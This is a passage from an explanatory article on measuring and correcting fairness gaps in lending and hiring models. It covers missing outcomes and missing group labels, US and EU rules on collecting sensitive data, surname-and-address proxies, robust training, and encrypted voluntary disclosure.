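The fairness constraint uses the current applicants, whose features are complete, instead of past applicants. However, the first stage may eliminate someone who would have done well in the interview. Goel and colleagues prove that the chance of doing worse than the earlier method is at most the chance that a person right at the final cut-off would have failed the first stage. The proof assumes that a better final score never makes a good first-stage score less likely.

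In tests on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, DF² selected people about as accurately as the method given the full joint distribution. These tests covered the selection rule but not the probabilities in the first step, which would be wrong if interviewers had relied on unrecorded impressions.

### Working with a range

A lender that cannot justify any of these assumptions can still calculate the range of true positive rates consistent with its borrowers' records. Suppose the new model would accept 26 of the 238 people in group 1 whom the old lender refused. If none of those 26 would repay and all the other 212 would, the model's true positive rate is 108/332, or 33%. If all 26 would repay and none of the 212 would, it is 134/146, or 92%.

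Even such a wide range can be enough to reject a model. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by error rates and fairness by acceptance rates. They test whether an existing algorithm would be efficient under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. An algorithm is efficient if no alternative could improve its accuracy for one group or its fairness without a loss elsewhere. If the algorithm fails the test, they construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help in US employment cases, where an employer may have to adopt a less discriminatory procedure that serves its purpose equally well. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

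Narrower ranges require a limit on how much refused people can differ from accepted ones. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) limits the ratio between the odds of the outcome for observed and unobserved people with the same features. If half of the accepted borrowers with a given record repay and the limit is 2, between a third and two thirds of the refused applicants with that record would repay. The data cannot determine the limit, so the lender has to justify the one it chooses.

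Mansouri also calculates which missing outcomes are most worth finding. These are outcomes that are uncertain and would greatly change the measured error, relative to the cost of finding them. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. The experiments measured a model's largest errors, not gaps between groups, and assumed that the outcomes already existed somewhere. A hospital may be able to find a missing diagnosis in another hospital's records, but a lender usually has to grant a loan to learn how a refused applicant would have handled it.

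## When group membership is not recorded

A lender that doesn't know its applicants' groups can't directly measure any gap between them, and it can't carry out at least one step of every method described so far. If it knows the groups but not whether refused applicants would have repaid, it can still compare acceptance rates.

| Method | Past applicants' groups unknown | New applicants' groups unknown |
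|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | The lender can't count each combination of group and outcome, so every weight stays at 1 | Works as usual |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | The lender can't calculate the disparity, and an adversary has nothing to predict | Usually works as usual |
| Group-specific thresholds | The lender can't estimate each group's error rates | The lender doesn't know which threshold applies |

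Even a few group labels are useful. If a random fifth of the loan pool stated their group, the lender could estimate the weights and gaps from about 200 people, including about 40 repayers from group 1. The estimates would be noisier than those from a fully labeled pool, but not skewed.

### Why group labels are missing

Some organisations never collected data on group membership. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their own company's software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. They took each patient's race from the clinical documents where these stated it, and left everyone else out of the comparison by race. Across the 7,166 cases audited, any difference in error rates was within five percentage points for most characteristics,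 but too few patients had a recorded race to support a firm conclusion about race. By leaving out the other patients, they also assumed that those whose documents mention race are typical of the rest.

Other organisations ask about group membership but don't get an answer. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with the job platform InfoJobs on monitoring hiring software. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, they warn that applicants who don't trust an employer may withhold sensitive information, which leaves the data sparse and unrepresentative.

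The law can also stop an organisation from asking. Under Regulation B, a US lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* sets out the main exceptions:

- Home loans: lenders generally have to request this kind of information so that regulators can monitor them.
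- Small-business loans: many lenders have to collect the ethnicity, race and sex of a business's main owners. According to KPMG, amendments that took effect on 30 June 2026 narrowed this requirement.
- Self-tests: a lender may ask in order to check its own compliance. It has to tell applicants that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate on the basis of the answer or of a refusal to give one.

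A mortgage lender can therefore compare its decisions by race, while a credit-card company usually can't unless it runs a self-test. The self-test exception is for checking compliance, so it doesn't clearly permit lenders to use applicants' answers to train a model or set thresholds. Lenders also have less reason to run self-tests than before. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations.

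### The European exception for bias testing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover sex and age, which are ordinary personal data. The original AI Act added an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a.

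Providers of high-risk systems may still use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, now may too, as may providers and deployers of all other AI systems. For these newly covered organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the exception has to meet six conditions:

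- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
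- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

While the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such uses remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" requirement for everyone.

Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, which applies from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring. Article 4a also does not oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity, so a bank without ethnicity data still has to find a lawful way to get it.

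A developer can reweight data or train with a fairness penalty, then delete the group labels. But group-specific thresholds would require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion rule.

It is less clear whether the exception covers a system already in use. Before the amendment passed, He and colleagues read the proposal as limited to training, validation and testing data. The final wording for deployers doesn't mention these datasets, so a deployer could argue that the exception also covers monitoring.

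### Guessing the group from name and address

A lender without group labels can estimate them from other information. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. With two groups,

odds of group 1 = odds given the surname × (share of group 1 living in the area / share of group 0 living there)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1, and the applicant's area is home to 0.3% of group 1 and 0.1% of group 0. The odds that the applicant belongs to group 1 are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of 56%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

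An analyst might count anyone with a more than 50% chance of belonging to group 1 as a member. This applicant would then count fully as a member of group 1, despite a 44% chance of belonging to group 0. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) analyse the resulting errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

Suppose the loan pool has 500 people from each of two areas, and address is the only clue to group membership. Group 1 makes up 20% of area A and 60% of area B, so thresholding assigns everyone in area A to group 0 and everyone in area B to group 1. Weighting people by their probabilities instead counts each person in area B as 0.6 of a member of group 1 and 0.4 of a member of group 0.

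The real acceptance gap is 22 points, but it could arise in different ways:

| How the gap arises | Accepted in area A | Accepted in area B | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have nearly the same rate within each area | 398 of 500 | 134 of 500 | 53 points | 22 points |
| Group 0 has a rate of 62% and group 1 of 40% in both areas | 288 of 500 | 244 of 500 | 9 points | 4 points |

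In the first case, thresholding exaggerates the gap because it counts 200 people from group 0 who live in the less successful area as group 1, and 100 people from group 1 who live in the more successful area as group 0. In the second case, the same mistakes mix people with different acceptance rates, which hides most of the gap.

Weighting is right only in the first case. In general,

real gap = weighted gap + average of p(1 − p)δ / (π₀π₁)

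where p is group 1's share of a person's area, δ is group 0's acceptance rate minus group 1's within that area, and π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of all applicants. If the lender favours group 0 among neighbours, δ is positive and weighting understates the gap.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both approaches on public mortgage data that records race, using location as the proxy. Thresholding generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

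The formula also raises a serious objection, because the error depends on how differently the lender treats neighbours from different groups, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. The analyst can't calculate this difference from names and addresses alone. Supporters can reply that a modest sample with known groups is enough to estimate δ and correct the result. That works if the sample resembles the other applicants, so a lender can't simply apply a δ estimated from its mortgage applicants to its credit card applicants.

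Guessing an applicant's group can also reveal something the applicant chose not to disclose. He and colleagues suggest making these guesses only inside an encrypted calculation that releases group totals, so that no guess about an individual is stored.

### Reporting a range of possible gaps

A lender can report every gap consistent with its data instead of choosing one estimate. In the first case above, area A has 398 accepted and 102 refused applicants. Its 100 members of group 1 could all be among the accepted or all among the refused. In area B, anywhere from none to all of the 134 accepted applicants could belong to group 1.

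Group 1's overall acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 59%. As it rises, group 0's falls from 89% to 50%. The gap could be anywhere from 89 points in favour of group 0 to 9 points in favour of group 1. Adding more applicants from the same two areas would not narrow this range.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2020) show that combining a lender's records with census data generally can't determine a single value for a disparity measure, and they derive the tightest possible ranges for several such measures. For equal opportunity, the lender would do the same calculation among people who repaid, using estimates of the groups' shares of repayers in each area.

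A range of −9 to 89 points is of little use for deciding whether to change a model. Better proxies, such as areas or surnames more closely tied to one group, narrow the range. Assuming that the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 10 points within each area also narrows it, to between 14 and 30 points under the weighted formula. If the lender can defend the 10-point limit, it can conclude that group 1 is at a disadvantage. A single estimate would also rest on an assumption about treatment within areas, but readers would be less likely to notice it.

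### Protecting the worst-served people without labels

Some training methods don't try to identify the groups. The simplest form of distributionally robust training minimises the average loss among the fraction α of people with the highest losses, whatever groups they belong to. Any group that makes up at least α of the population has an average loss no higher than this.

Suppose model 1 gives 600 people a loss of 0.2 and the other 400 a loss of 0.8, while model 2 gives them losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training selects model 1 because its average loss is lower, at 0.44 against 0.48. With α = 40%, robust training selects model 2 because the worst-served 400 people have an average loss of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Robust training requires no information about what those people have in common.

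Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use a smoother version in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their method treats losses below a cut-off as zero and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. They were concerned about a feedback loop in which people leave a service that works badly for them, so the next model has even less data on their group.

The method works only if some errors have a larger loss than others. If every wrong decision has a loss of 1 and every right one a loss of 0, all 240 of the loan classifier's errors fall among the worst-served 400 people. The average loss for those 400 people is 240/400, so minimising it is the same as minimising the total number of errors.

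High losses are also an unreliable sign of disadvantage. They may belong to people whose outcomes are impossible to predict or whose records are wrong, and robust training then spends its effort on noise. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) address this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. A second model, the adversary, gives each person i the weight

1 + n × fᵢ / Σ fⱼ

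where n is the number of training examples and fᵢ is the adversary's output for that person's features and outcome. The adversary tries to raise the weighted loss and the classifier tries to lower it. A simple adversary can't single out recording errors scattered at random. It can only raise the weights of people with some recognisable combination of features and outcome.

This answers the objection for random errors. It doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group, or if the adversary can't identify the people who are badly served. As with reweighing, the weights may also lose much of their effect in a network that fits every training example.

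Both methods aim for a minimum quality of prediction, so they can still leave large gaps in acceptance or true positive rates. Unlike methods that use group labels, they can protect groups that nobody thought to record. But without group labels, the developer can't check which groups benefited.

### An audit with the labels hidden

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar tested whether missing group labels change which method an audit recommends. The study used four census tasks: income, employment, public health insurance and change of address. Tomar divided the data for each task in 28 ways, by year or state, and ran each division with five random seeds, for 560 combinations.

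In each combination, Tomar used the audit to choose among ordinary training, reweighing, equalised-odds thresholds and two methods that create artificial training examples by mixing real ones. Tomar made this choice by four criteria, such as the smallest equalised-odds gap among methods that lost no more than one point of accuracy. Tomar then repeated the audit under ten conditions that hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods. This produced 22,400 comparisons with the recommendations made with complete labels.

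| Labels available to the methods | Recommendation changed, labels hidden at random | Recommendation changed, labels hidden more often for smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | – |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | – |

Overall, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with another seed, it changed in 53.8%.

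The 60.2% figure for no group labels is partly an artefact, because reweighing and one of the mixing methods then become identical to ordinary training. The audit breaks ties alphabetically, so it can recommend the same model under a different name. Counting identical models as one reduces the figure to 43.7%.

Missing labels may still matter more than this comparison suggests. Hiding labels left the sample of people unchanged, but changing the seed also selected different people. Tomar acknowledges that rerunning the audit on the same people would give a lower baseline, which some of the missing-label results might exceed. The 53.8% baseline is itself a concern, because two audits with complete labels disagreed more often than they agreed.

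Tomar also hid group labels from training and threshold adjustments, but used all of them to measure the gaps and choose a method. The study therefore shows how well the methods work when labels are missing, not how well an auditor could measure disparities without them. An auditor who lacked half the labels would also have noisier and possibly skewed measurements. Tomar simulated only one way of losing labels unevenly. The results also depended somewhat on the model. With random forests instead of logistic regression, hiding labels changed 41.1% of recommendations.

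A separate finding concerns the cost of the thresholds, averaged over all the runs:

| Change relative to ordinary training | Reweighing | Equalised-odds thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds gap between race-by-sex groups | −0.4 points | −8.7 points |
| Accuracy, whole population | 0.0 points | −13.3 points |
| Accuracy, worst-off race-by-sex group | −0.1 points | −13.3 points |

Tomar describes the equal losses as levelling down. Part of the loss arises because the threshold method maximises balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), while the other methods maximise ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group.

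A different group was often worst off after the adjustment, so equal losses in the table don't prove that every group lost equally. When Tomar followed each group separately, the hardest-hit group's extra loss in balanced accuracy was no larger than the differences between ordinary reruns. An auditor would rarely recommend these thresholds anyway, because only 1.7% of the cases in which they narrowed a race or sex gap kept accuracy within one point of ordinary training.

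Tomar recommends that audits report how many labels were available, which groups lost them and how often a rerun changes the result. New York City's law on automated hiring tools already requires published audits to include the number of people with no recorded demographic category.

### Voluntary disclosure and encrypted computation

People may be more willing to state their group if the organisation judging them can't see the answer. He and colleagues designed a system for monitoring hiring software on this principle. Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, which is doubtful when an employer asks a job applicant. In their design, an independent third party asks instead, and only after applicants know whether they got the job. It works as follows:

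1. An applicant visits the third party's page under a pseudonymous identifier and may state their group, which the system converts to a number g. If they decline, g is −1.
2. The third party draws a random number r and splits g into two shares, g + r and −r. It sends the first to the employer, keeps the second and deletes g and r.
3. The two organisations' computers jointly calculate totals, such as the number of people hired from each group, without revealing either share to the other side. The calculation leaves out anyone with a value of −1.
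4. The employer sees only the results for whole groups.

If g is 1 and r is 5,812, the employer receives 5,813 and the third party keeps −5,812. Neither number alone reveals the group. Because people who decline also produce a pair of shares, the employer can't tell who answered. The protection assumes that both organisations follow the procedure and don't combine their shares.

InfoJobs ran the system on about 1.8 million applications from 687,638 people, which took 46 minutes. In separate tests on artificial data, the encrypted results matched ordinary calculations almost exactly. But InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used the age and gender that candidates had already given the platform. The trial shows that the calculation is practical on a large scale, but it did not test whether applicants would disclose their ethnicity.

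Encryption also can't correct for who chooses to answer. Suppose a lender uses the same system. In group 0, half of the applicants disclose their group, whether they were accepted or refused. In group 1, half of the accepted applicants disclose it, but only a quarter of the refused ones do.

| | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 372 of 600 (62%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 22 points |
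| Applicants who disclose | 186 of 300 (62%) | 80 of 140 (57%) | 5 points |

The measured gap is wrong because disclosure depends on the decision. A low response rate in one group would not distort it by itself. If only a quarter of group 1 disclosed their group, but accepted and refused applicants did so at the same rate, the group's measured acceptance rate would still be about 40%. Asking after the decision makes consent more credible, but it gives refused applicants a reason not to answer. According to He and colleagues, researchers don't yet know how hiring results affect people's willingness to disclose.

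To correct for this, the lender could weight the people who answer so that they match all applicants on recorded information. Since 50% of accepted applicants and 37% of refused ones disclosed their group, it could count each accepted respondent 2 times and each refused respondent 2.7 times. In this example, the gap would still appear to be 5 points, because refused applicants in group 1 disclose less often than refused applicants in group 0. The lender can't see that difference without knowing the groups of the people who declined to answer.

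It could report a range instead, but with group membership unknown for 560 of the 1,000 people, the gap could be anywhere from 61 points in favour of group 0 to 54 points in favour of group 1. Narrowing the range without further assumptions would require more people to state their group, which may depend on whether they trust the organisation that asks.
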